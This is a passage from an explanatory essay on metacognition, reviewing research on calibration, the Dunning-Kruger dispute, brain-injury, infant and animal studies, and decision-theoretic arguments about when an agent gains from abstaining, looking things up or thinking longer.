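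This is good evidence that nearly everyone has some metacognitive sensitivity. It doesn't show that it is high, because Rahnev and colleagues chose a measure that reliably shows the direction of the link but is a poor guide to its strength. Of the 145 datasets, 89 concern perception, so they are weaker evidence about whether a doctor or an investor recognises the limits of their expertise.

### Overconfidence depends on the question

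A person can have good sensitivity and still be badly calibrated, as Ben was in the earlier example. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed research up to 1980 in *Calibration of probabilities* (1982) and found that people were usually overconfident. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a project for the US Office of Naval Research, gives typical figures from that review. People might be 80% confident on average but get 65% of the answers right. As their stated confidence rises from 50% to 100%, their accuracy might rise only from 50% to 80%, so they would be wrong one time in five when they claim to be certain.

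People do even worse when they estimate quantities. Researchers ask them for a range that has a 98% chance of containing the true value. In the studies reviewed, the true value fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time, rather than the expected 2%, according to a summary reproduced in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023).

Overconfidence also grows as questions get harder, because confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. For example, someone who scores 90% on an easy quiz with an average confidence of 88% is slightly underconfident. If the same person scores 60% on a hard quiz with an average confidence of 75%, they are overconfident by 15 points.

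The choice of questions therefore strongly affects how overconfident people appear. Researchers have usually chosen moderately or very difficult ones, as Perceptronics points out. In a 1991 study, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked people which of two German cities had more inhabitants. Overconfidence almost disappeared when the cities were drawn at random from all the large ones, but it returned with a set of questions selected in the usual way.

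Trick questions can't be the whole explanation, though. Perceptronics describes three experiments in which participants predicted events such as the next month's elections and sports results. The experimenters did not know the outcomes either, so they could not have picked questions because the answers were surprising. Participants' confidence followed almost the same pattern as other people's had on questions of similar difficulty about past facts.

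The word "overconfidence" also covers several errors. Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguish three in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when someone who got six answers right believes they got eight. Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, as when people give ranges that are too narrow.

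Moore and Healy gave people trivia quizzes and found that overestimation and overplacement often moved in opposite directions. After hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. After easy ones, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's. Suppose everyone expects to score five out of ten on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores two. A participant who senses that it went badly might guess three for herself and four for the others. She would then overestimate her own score but wrongly rank herself below the others. Overprecision was the most persistent of the three errors.

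### What feedback can improve

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to poor calibration, and Lichtenstein and colleagues found them quite well calibrated. Forecasters typically have several years' experience of stating probabilities, and they soon learn the outcome. Few other people get such regular feedback on their confidence. Some forecasters also seemed to avoid overconfidence when giving ranges for quantities such as the next day's highest temperature, though Lichtenstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to training, experience, special instructions or the quantities themselves.

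Laboratory training also improves calibration, within limits. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants improved with intensive practice and feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training, so average overconfidence hides large differences between people.

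According to Perceptronics, warnings, higher stakes and clearer instructions made no difference to overconfidence. Asking people to list reasons why their answer might be wrong reduced overconfidence in earlier studies, but asking for reasons both for and against their answer did not help in a later one.

In another of the project's studies, researchers gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight academic experts on confidence judgements, 15 people who had received training a year earlier, and 12 people without training. The untrained group was typically overconfident on all but the easiest questions, and the trained group did somewhat better. The experts had eliminated their average overconfidence and were even slightly underconfident, but their confidence still varied far too little with how much they knew about each question. Perceptronics concludes that the experts had made a technical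 correction by choosing lower numbers, and that matching confidence more closely to knowledge would require a change in how people think.

### Understanding, categories and reasons

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a definite answer. People are less aware of gaps in their understanding of how things work. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices exposed gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell more for devices than for procedures, film plots or facts such as the names of capital cities.

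One plausible reason is that people notice when they can't recall a capital city, while a vague picture of how a zip works feels like an explanation until they have to describe the steps. The illusion is easy to correct in any single case. People can detect the gap, but they don't do so until something makes them test their understanding.

Hampton and colleagues found a similar contrast between facts and other kinds of knowledge. In their first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half the students had to choose between true and false. The rest could also choose "unsure", and were told to answer true or false only when they were completely certain. If people can identify what they don't know, removing the statements they doubt should leave answers that change less between sessions.

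Consistency rose from 82% to 90% for general knowledge when students had an "unsure" option. The option didn't help with statements about categories, such as whether an olive is a fruit, where consistency was 82% without it and 81% with it, or with statements about the students' own lives. The experiment was small, and consistent answers are not necessarily accurate, but further experiments on concepts and personal identity also found no benefit. Even for general knowledge, when students were "100% sure" that a statement was true, they gave a different response about a fifth of the time a week later.

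People can be mistaken about their own reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

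Kozuch and Nichols (2011) recount another of Nisbett and Wilson's examples, in which participants took a fake pill before receiving electric shocks. Experimenters told some of them that the pill would cause effects such as a racing heart, which are symptoms of fear. Those participants accepted four times as much shock on average as the other participants, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. When an interviewer asked why they had taken so much, they did not mention the pill, and a typical reply was "I used to build radios and stuff when I was 13 or 14".

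People in these studies confidently explained their choices without knowing what had caused them. This doesn't show that people lack access to all their mental states, since a shopper may know which stockings she prefers without knowing what caused the preference. She also sees only one arrangement of the stockings, whereas the researchers could compare the choices of many shoppers. Nisbett and Wilson argued that such explanations come from general theories about why people do things, since outside observers who had to guess the reasons gave similar ones. If they are right, these reports are not introspection in the strict sense, which requires a report to depend causally on the internal state it describes.

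In a study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning details found only in the photograph they had rejected, such as earrings. The study shows that people can give a fluent and specific account of their own reasons that is false. The result may not apply to choices people care about, since choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to most people.

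### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The most famous claim about poor self-knowledge is that the least skilled people are also the least aware of their shortcomings. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they ranked against other students. The lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The highest-scoring quarter underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing something well often takes the same skills as judging whether one has done it well. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar, for example, can't notice that she has broken it. In another experiment, a short course in logic helped low scorers see how badly they had done.

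Kruger and Dunning found that low scorers generally rated themselves below high scorers, but the gap in self-ratings was far smaller than the gap in performance. Popular accounts of this result often add that incompetent people think they are better than experts, which the studies did not find.

In 2002 Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect could produce the same graph. Regression to the mean occurs when two measurements are imperfectly correlated, so that people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. For example, the sons of very tall men are usually tall, but on average they are closer to normal height than their fathers. Similarly, people with the lowest test scores will tend to give self-estimates closer to the middle. The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to rate themselves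 above average on many tasks.

A simple formula shows how these combine. Suppose people's estimates of their own percentile are scattered equally widely around this line, whatever their skill:

Estimated percentile = 65 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

The 0.2 means estimates rise by only two points for every ten points of actual rank, which produces the regression. The 65 means the average person claims to be at the 65th percentile. Replacing it with 50 removes the better-than-average effect.

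| Group by test score | Average actual percentile | Estimate with regression only | Estimate with both effects | Error with both effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 12.5 | 42.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 47.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Highest quarter | 87.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

The last column looks much like Kruger and Dunning's result. The lowest quarter greatly overestimate themselves and the highest quarter slightly underestimate themselves, even though everyone has equally poor insight under the formula.

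This objection undermines only the claim that unskilled people have less insight than skilled ones. It doesn't show that people know how they rank, because a slope of 0.2 would mean that everyone's self-estimates barely track their performance. But the slope may be flat partly because a short test measures skill imprecisely. Even people who knew their true skill exactly would give estimates that didn't quite match their scores.

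Later researchers looked for patterns that regression to the mean would not produce. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski reasoned that if low scorers had less insight, their self-estimates should be more widely scattered, or the line relating self-estimates to test scores should bend at the low end. They asked 929 people to rate their own intelligence, gave them a reasoning test, and found neither pattern.

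That is strong evidence against a large effect in self-ratings of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out one elsewhere. Fleming and Lau point out that an overall self-rating reflects modesty or boastfulness as well as insight. It also can't show whether someone recognises individual mistakes. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic studies with much larger samples. They compared mathematical models of how people estimate their scores, and the results favoured a model in which low performers are less able to tell whether their answers are correct. So Kruger and Dunning's explanation may be partly right, even though their graph exaggerates the difference.

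The pattern also depends on how hard the task is. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found in 2006 that on harder tasks the best performers judged their rank less accurately than the worst performers did. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that most people think they have done worse than others when a task is hard, which is true of the worst performers.

### Which kinds of self-knowledge are reliable?

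Premise 1 is true if it means that people's confidence usually distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance. Almost all healthy adults can make this distinction on simple tasks and use it to withhold many of their wrong answers. They can also quickly recognise when they know nothing about a subject. These abilities are the most reliable, but they work poorly when a wrong answer comes easily to mind.

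People can learn to be better calibrated through prompt, repeated feedback, though they improve mostly on the kind of task that supplied the feedback. Trying to explain a mechanism also makes them more aware of how well they understand it. Much of the time, though, people are neither well calibrated nor aware of how well they understand things.

People usually don't know what caused their choices when the influence was subtle, and they are poor at judging how they rank against others. They seldom discover either error in everyday life. Someone who can't remember a name notices at once, but a shopper who is wrong about why she chose a product may never find out. If general intelligence required accurate self-knowledge of these kinds, most people would not qualify.

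## Can people and animals be intelligent with poor self-knowledge?

People can be intelligent with poor self-knowledge. Brain injury can roughly halve one kind of metacognitive efficiency without lowering performance on the task, and small children learn a great deal while overestimating what they know. Refuting the strictest claim that metacognition is necessary would require a person or animal that is intelligent but has no metacognition at all, which is much harder to find.

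### What the loss of an ability can show

Psychologists who study brain injury look for dissociations, which are cases where someone lacks one ability but keeps another. One well-documented case of a person with general intelligence but no metacognition would refute the claim that metacognition is strictly necessary for general intelligence. A person with accurate self-knowledge but low intelligence would show only that metacognition isn't sufficient.

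Researchers often want a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. This helps to rule out the possibility that both abilities depend on the same brain system and one test is just harder. A single patient can disprove the claim that an ability is necessary for intelligence, but only with good evidence that the patient has lost the ability completely and that their intelligence is intact across a wide range of tasks.

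Most real patients have lost only part of their metacognition. A person who donates a kidney can live a normal life, which shows that people don't need two kidneys, but not that they can live with none. Similarly, an intelligent patient with half the normal level of metacognition shows that intelligence doesn't require the normal level, though it may still require some lower level. Even this limited result matters for the argument about AI, which needs a threshold that excludes machines but not people. Adult patients also can't show whether people need metacognition to acquire intelligence, since they had it while growing up.

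### Do people with higher IQs know themselves better?

Ohtani and Hisasaka (2018) combined 149 samples from 118 articles and found only a weak correlation between metacognition and scores on intelligence tests. If intelligence depended heavily on metacognition, we would expect a stronger correlation. Metacognition was also weakly correlated with academic performance, and it still predicted academic performance when they controlled for intelligence, so it seems to help with learning in ways that intelligence tests don't measure.

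The correlations depended on how researchers measured metacognition. *Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report* explains that many researchers use questionnaires, in which people rate how well statements describe their own behavior. A statement might be about checking one's progress towards a goal. But people need self-knowledge to answer accurately. A student who never checks her work may believe that she does, and she will get a high score.

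In a think-aloud study, people describe what they are doing while they work on a problem, and researchers look for signs of planning, checking and correction. This records what people do rather than what they believe they do. But planning well is also part of solving problems well, so some of the correlation with intelligence may be built into the method. Confidence-based measures compare people's confidence in each answer with whether it was right, which avoids both relying on people's beliefs about what they do and counting good planning as metacognition. They cover much less of metacognition, though, because they measure monitoring but not what people do about their doubts.

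These methods can give different answers to the same question. *Students With High Metacognition Are Favourable Towards Individualism When Anxious* describes an earlier study in which a think-aloud measure was strongly related to problem solving but a questionnaire was not. In the paper's own data, neither a questionnaire nor metacognitive efficiency was related to problem solving.

Confidence-based studies also need to use metacognitive efficiency, or a more intelligent person might appear to know herself better only because she finds the questions easier. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reviewed research on memory and decision-making and concluded that the accuracy of people's self-judgements differs from person to person and can vary independently of their performance.

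Metacognitive efficiency seems to be a fairly stable trait. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compared it across four tasks, two of which tested memory, one visual perception and one executive function. Efficiency was correlated in five of the six pairs of tasks, including visual perception and memory for facts, even though people who did well on one of those two tasks did not tend to do well on the other. People who monitor themselves well in one area therefore often do so in others, and general skill at the tasks doesn't seem to be the reason.

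A weak correlation between metacognition and IQ means that differences in metacognition explain little of the variation in people's scores. It doesn't show that people would score as well with no metacognition, because almost everyone tested may have had as much as the tests require. IQ tests may also miss the situations in which metacognition matters most. Son and Hausman (2024), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, distinguish the cognitive abilities that standard tests measure from the expression of intelligence in life. On a test, the examiner chooses the problems and a confident mistake usually loses no more marks than a blank, whereas an investor has to decide which problems to work on and can lose everything through one confident mistake.

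### Brain injury can impair monitoring and spare performance

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, compared seven patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, with 11 patients with damage to the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and 19 healthy people. The seven prefrontal patients had all had surgery for a tumour, epilepsy or both at least six months earlier.

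Everyone did two tasks of 200 trials each. In the perception task, they saw two circles for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. The computer made the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after a wrong one, which kept everyone's accuracy at about the same level. In the memory task, they studied lists of 50 words, then picked the word in each pair that had been on the list. After every choice they rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

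To calculate metacognitive efficiency, Fleming and colleagues first measured how well each person could tell the two options apart (d′). They then worked out what d′ an ideal observer would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as that person's (meta-d′), and divided meta-d′ by d′. If a patient has a d′ of 1 and an efficiency of 0.46, her confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 0.46. An efficiency of 1 means that her confidence reflects all the information she used to answer.

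| | Prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 7 | 11 | 19 |
| Average IQ | 96 | 102 | 112 |
| Right answers on the dots task | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Metacognitive efficiency, dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Metacognitive efficiency, words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients judged the dots as well as the other participants, and their average confidence was similar, but their confidence was a much worse indicator of which answers were right. People can therefore do a task normally while being poor at judging how well they are doing it.

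The patients' average IQ was lower than the healthy group's, though still close to the population average of 100. Differences in IQ don't seem to explain the result, because the two groups of patients had similar IQs and the difference in metacognition remained when Fleming and colleagues controlled for IQ. Participants with higher IQs tended to have better memory and to distinguish smaller differences in the number of dots, but the researchers found no effect of IQ on metacognitive efficiency. They note that two earlier studies of healthy people also found no relationship. These samples are too small to rule out a modest relationship.

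The patients had not lost metacognition in general. Their efficiency was well above zero on the dots task and about as good as it could be on the memory task. Fleming and colleagues concluded that different brain systems support metacognition for perception and for memory. They acknowledge that damage to a single shared system could produce the same pattern if judging one's own perception is harder, but they think this is less likely because both tasks asked for the same kind of confidence judgement. Under either explanation, these patients are evidence that an IQ in the average range doesn't require normal metacognition for perception. They can't show what intelligence would be like without any metacognition.

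### Patients who don't know that they are ill

Some patients don't know that they have a disability. Doctors call this anosognosia, a term the neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced in 1914 for people who seemed unaware that one side of their body was paralysed. Such a patient may talk sensibly about her family and the news, yet insist that her left leg works normally and fall when she tries to get out of bed.

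The patient can reason and talk without knowing an obvious fact about herself, but her lack of awareness may be limited to the paralysis. She may still say that she can't remember a name or ask someone to repeat a question she hasn't understood. An opponent of premise 3 would need to test those abilities too before citing her as a person without metacognition.

Anosognosia is also common in Alzheimer's disease. *Thinking about thinking*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, reports that people with the disease can have trouble judging their own memory, independently of their memory problems. Some studies have found better insight than the patients' memory performance would suggest, and others have found worse. But Alzheimer's disease eventually damages many cognitive abilities, so people with it are poor examples of intact general intelligence.

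Anosognosia is better evidence of what self-knowledge is for. Fleming and colleagues list several conditions in which people often lack awareness of their difficulties, including Alzheimer's disease, traumatic brain injury, schizophrenia and drug addiction. Across these conditions, people with poor awareness tend to participate less in rehabilitation, take their medication less reliably and manage everyday difficulties less well. Someone who thinks her memory is fine has no reason to write a shopping list or put her pills in a labelled box. The severity of the illness may explain some of these problems, but patients can keep many abilities and still have trouble with tasks that depend on knowing which abilities they have lost. This supports the modest claim that some tasks require self-knowledge, unless somebody else supplies it, as when a relative reminds the patient to take her pills.

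### Small children overestimate themselves but ask for help

Children are a better test of whether people need metacognition to acquire general intelligence. Preschool children tend to overestimate what they know and how well they will do, but they are extremely good learners. This suggests that people can learn a great deal without being able to report accurately what they know.

Young children show more awareness of their own ignorance when researchers watch what they do instead of asking them. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) varied how much three- and four-year-olds knew about what was in a box. The children took their own ignorance into account fairly accurately when deciding whether to tell another person about the contents, but tended to overestimate their knowledge when the researchers asked them directly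 whether they knew.

Even younger children can act on their uncertainty. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016), 80 infants aged 20 months tried to remember which of two boxes contained a toy, then pointed to a box after a delay of 3 to 12 seconds. On some trials a curtain had hidden the toy's placement, so they could only guess. The researchers taught half the infants that they could ask a parent for help instead of pointing. The other half were not taught this, and their parents did not respond if the infants looked to them.

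The infants who could ask for help pointed to the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for those who could not (chance was 50%). They gave about as many right answers as the others but fewer wrong ones, as we would expect if they asked for help when they were about to make a mistake. If they had just been more motivated, they should have given more right answers. They also asked more often after longer delays and when they had not seen where the toy went.

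The infants behind this average differed widely. Of the 40 who had been taught to ask for help, 14 never did, and they were right only 56% of the time, compared with 72% for those who sometimes asked and sometimes pointed. The 14 may have been overconfident, or they may not have understood that they could ask.

Goupil and colleagues point out that the infants had little chance to learn to avoid the kinds of trial that seldom led to a toy, since each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty. They add that requests for help did not become more common during the experiment. Infants in the untrained group did not look to their parents more often when the task was harder, which is evidence against the idea that infants turn to a parent automatically when nothing comes to mind.

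Infants show signs of similar abilities in their first year or so. Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise found in *I don't know but I know who to ask* that 12-month-olds looked to the better-informed adult, and only when they needed information. Goupil and Kouider found in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (2016) that infants too young to talk used their confidence to decide whether to keep or change a choice. After mistakes, the infants' brains also produced an electrical signal that is a well-known sign of error monitoring in adults.

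Children later learn to express their ignorance to others. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study that followed 64 American children from 14 to 42 months of age. By 22 months, a fifth had turned up their palms to show they didn't know something, and by 42 months almost half had. They began to say things like "I don't know" between 22 and 26 months. Three-year-olds can say when they know something completely and when they don't know it at all, but they struggle to report partial knowledge until school age.

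This evidence makes it implausible that people need accurate, explicit self-knowledge to become intelligent, since so much learning happens before they have it. But infants already seem to have a simpler kind of metacognition, and early learning may depend on it, so they aren't examples of people becoming intelligent without any metacognition.

### Animals that decline a test

In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published one of the first studies of uncertainty in an animal. They trained a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle for a high tone of fixed pitch and another for any lower tone. A third response let it escape to an easier trial. The dolphin mostly escaped when the tones were so close in pitch that it was likely to make a mistake, and people behaved in nearly the same way on a comparable task.

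An animal could learn to escape from particular tones without sensing its own uncertainty. Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001) dealt with this problem by testing memory. Each of two monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, was tested on picking it out from several others. Before the test appeared, the monkeys could sometimes skip it for a less attractive food, but at other times they had to take it.

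The monkeys' memory got worse after long delays, and they skipped more tests. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* recounts that when they could skip tests, their accuracy stayed high even after these delays. They chose before they saw the test pictures, so they could not simply have been avoiding pictures that looked difficult. Two monkeys are a small sample, but in the later study *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six other monkeys judged their memories accurately both before and during a test.

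*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews many later experiments. In one type, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, and an ape can bend down and look inside before it chooses. Apes look more often when they haven't seen where the food went. When researchers made looking harder, apes cut down on unnecessary looks but kept looking when they needed to. In a computer task, chimpanzees had to walk to a food dispenser before they learned whether their answer was right. They set off more often after right answers.

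Monkeys can also misjudge their own memory in ways that people do. Rhesus monkeys were more confident about their memory of high-contrast pictures than of low-contrast ones, though they remembered both equally well.

Evidence of metacognition differs between species. Capuchin monkeys seldom chose to escape difficult trials, and they often looked into tubes when they could already see the food. The only study of lemurs found no sign of metacognition. The capuchin results are weak evidence that an animal can be intelligent without metacognition, because capuchins responded to their own likely errors in some experiments. They also seem more willing to take risks than macaques, which would make them less inclined to escape.

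### Carruthers's objection

The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that any of these animals is monitoring its own mind. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that an animal can avoid a difficult trial because it expects the trial to go badly. A monkey faced with two lines of almost equal length expects that neither choice is likely to bring food and that a mistake will mean a boring delay, so it prefers to skip the trial. Its thoughts are all about the lines, the food and the delay. Carruthers and Williams call such thoughts first-order, as opposed to metacognitive thoughts such as "I'm not sure which line is longer".

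In their view, a mental process doesn't count as metacognition just because it controls another. Attention controls what we perceive, but nobody calls it metacognition. They also give little weight to people's reports that they skip trials because they feel unsure, since Nisbett and Wilson found that people often misidentify the causes of their behavior.

They have some experimental support. Carruthers had suggested that capuchins skip few trials because they are less sensitive to risk. When researchers later gave capuchins a choice between six items instead of two, which reduced the chance of guessing correctly from 50% to less than 20%, the monkeys began to skip difficult trials. In another experiment, which Carruthers and Williams helped to run, autistic and non-autistic adults did a skipping task like those used with monkeys and rated their confidence in their answers. Performance on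 the two tasks was almost completely uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others at skipping but less well at judging their confidence. This suggests that the two tasks require different abilities, though Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that both abilities could still be kinds of metacognition.

Other researchers think this definition is too strict. Proust (2019) suggests that the Greek prefix "meta" makes it tempting to assume that metacognition must consist of thoughts about thoughts, which would require concepts such as knowledge and belief. Hampton (2019) concludes that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive" and that some of their metacognition seems to depend on introspection.

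Experiments on the brain make it harder to explain animals' confidence judgements solely by the risk they see in the task. According to Subias and colleagues, disrupting part of a monkey's prefrontal cortex can make its confidence judgements worse without affecting its accuracy on the task. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, traced monkeys' judgements of their own memory to one such region. This resembles the dissociation in human patients and suggests that monkeys evaluate their decisions through a process partly separate from the one that makes them. Carruthers could reply that the separate process assesses risk. But if it does so by registering how strong a memory is, and the monkey uses the result to decide what to do, the process counts as monitoring in Nelson and Narens's functional sense, whether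 or not the monkey has a concept of memory.

Animal experiments can't establish that an AI system needs metacognition to be generally intelligent, whether Carruthers or his critics are right. If Carruthers is right, animals can recognise risky choices, look for missing information and avoid mistakes without metacognition, so an AI system might be able to do so too. If his critics are right, monkeys have metacognition, but nobody thinks they have human-level general intelligence. In that case metacognition can't be what separates people from less intelligent creatures, though it could still be necessary for general intelligence.

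## Would any generally intelligent agent have to track its own ignorance?

Experiments on people and animals can't show what every possible intelligence needs. The strongest theoretical case for premise 3 instead starts from a problem that any agent faces. Every agent, whether a person or a program, has limited time and knowledge, so it has to decide when to stop thinking, look something up, ask for help or explore. According to this argument, an agent that can't tell what it doesn't know will make these decisions badly and fail at many tasks.

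The argument works for agents whose mistakes have bad consequences and who have a better option than guessing. But it shows only that their behavior must vary with their uncertainty, which may not require them to have any beliefs about themselves.

### When does it pay to leave a question blank?

Suppose an exam awards one point for a right answer, deducts three for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. If a student has probability p of being right, her expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. This is above zero only when p is above 75%, so she should leave a question blank unless she is more than 75% confident. If the exam deducts c points for a wrong answer, the threshold is c / (1 + c).

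The exam has 100 questions. She has a 95% chance of being right on each of the 60 questions on familiar topics and a 30% chance on each of the 40 on unfamiliar ones. On average, she would get 57 familiar questions right and 3 wrong, for 57 − 9 = 48 points, and 12 unfamiliar questions right and 28 wrong, for 12 − 84 = −72 points. She would therefore score −24 if she answered everything and 48 if she answered only the familiar questions.

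The best policy changes with the penalty:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer everything | Answer only familiar questions | Answer nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 38 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | −24 | 48 | 0 |
| 20 | −551 | −3 | 0 |

If wrong answers lose no points, the student should answer every question, so knowing which ones she is likely to get wrong doesn't raise her score. If each wrong answer loses 20 points, she should leave even the familiar questions blank. Self-knowledge helps between these extremes. With a three-point penalty, a student who knew only that she gets 69% of questions right overall would do best to answer nothing, so being able to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones raises her score by 48 points. With a one-point penalty, she would answer everything and score 38, so the same ability adds only 16 points.

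She also needs the option of not answering. If the exam treated a blank as a wrong answer, she should always guess, whatever the penalty. Many tests of AI models give no credit for abstaining, which also rewards guessing. But many real tasks resemble the exam with a penalty of three. A pharmacist who can't read a prescription can phone the doctor, and giving the patient the wrong drug is much worse than a delay.

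### The value of looking something up

Now suppose the student can look up any answer in a completely reliable book, but loses half a point each time she does. On a familiar question, she averages 0.8 points if she answers from memory and gets 0.5 if she looks it up, so she should use her memory. On an unfamiliar question, she gets nothing if she leaves it blank and 0.5 if she looks it up. Using the book only for unfamiliar questions earns her 48 + 20 = 68 points, while looking everything up earns 50.

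The value of information is how much it would raise the expected result, before any deduction for obtaining it. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) traces this idea to Howard's information value theory, which concerns the economic advantage of reducing uncertainty. The book's answer is worth 0.2 points on a familiar question and one point on an unfamiliar one. The student should look up an answer only when its value exceeds the deduction. If the deduction were just 0.1 points, she should look up every answer and would score 90, compared with 84 for using the book selectively. When the deduction is that small, she doesn't need to know what she knows, just as she doesn't when there is no penalty for guessing.

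Asking someone for help works the same way, except that it also takes up the helper's time. Exploration is different because its benefits can last. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) analyses a learner that can accept a loss to consider a new family of explanations, and the benefit builds up over the remaining time. If the student loses 10 points by learning a new method and gains half a point on each later question, she comes out ahead only when more than 20 questions remain.

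### The value of thinking longer

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar reasoning to thought itself in 1991. Their theory, rational metareasoning, treats each step of thinking as an action with a cost and a possible benefit. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an ideal agent would decide whether to continue:

1. The agent works out the expected value of each action it could take now, given its current beliefs, and notes the best one.
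2. It considers a possible computation, such as checking a sum, and estimates how likely that computation is to lead to each of several new sets of beliefs.
3. For each new set of beliefs, it finds the value of the action that would then be best. It averages these values according to their probabilities.
4. It subtracts the value of the best action now and the cost of the computation. The result is the value of computation.
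5. It performs the computation with the highest value. If none has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

Suppose the student is 60% sure of an answer she reached by long division. Under the original scoring rule, with no book available, answering would lose her 0.6 points on average, so for now she should leave it blank. Checking her work is equally likely to raise her confidence to 95% or lower it to 25%. If her confidence rises, she will answer and earn 0.8 points on average. If it falls, she will leave the question blank. Checking thus gains her 0.4 points on average, and she should do it if she would earn less than that by spending the time elsewhere.

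Thinking longer helps with a decision only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose an agent is already 95% sure of its answer, and a check could only move its confidence to 85% or 99%. If it would give the answer in either case, the check is worthless.

*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that an ideal agent's average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation. If the student could find out for certain whether her answer was right, her expected score would rise from zero to 0.6. If each step of checking takes 0.1 points off her score, she should take at most six steps on average.

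However, working out the exact value of thinking can take more thought than the original problem. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that the calculation is generally intractable but can be approximated. One approximation is to look only one step ahead. *Selecting Computations* proves that whenever this shortcut favours more thinking, the ideal policy does too, so the shortcut can go wrong only by stopping too soon. For example, it would skip two checks that could change the student's mind only when done together.

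Current AI models don't seem to follow the theory closely. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* cites Fan and colleagues' 2026 study of reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models had a fixed amount of text to divide among several questions, and the points each question was worth only weakly affected how they divided it. This is evidence of poor control, but not necessarily of poor monitoring, because a model could detect which questions it was likely to get wrong and still ignore the points.

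### Does the agent need a model of itself?

An agent can act on its uncertainty without thinking about itself. Imagine a program that assigns probabilities to possible facts about the world, updates them on new evidence by Bayes's rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. When asked for the capital of Australia, it assigns a 60% probability to Canberra and 40% to Sydney. Under the exam's rules, answering "Canberra" would earn −0.6 on average, leaving the question blank would earn 0, and looking it up would earn 0.5, so the program looks it up.

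All of this program's probabilities are about Australia. It has no concept of knowledge and no record of how good its memory is, but it acts as someone aware of their own ignorance would. This is close to Carruthers's account of monkeys that skip difficult trials. We could say that the program tracks its ignorance implicitly, because the 60% represents its uncertainty, but it lacks the separate meta level that Nelson and Narens describe, which contains a model of the thinking below it.

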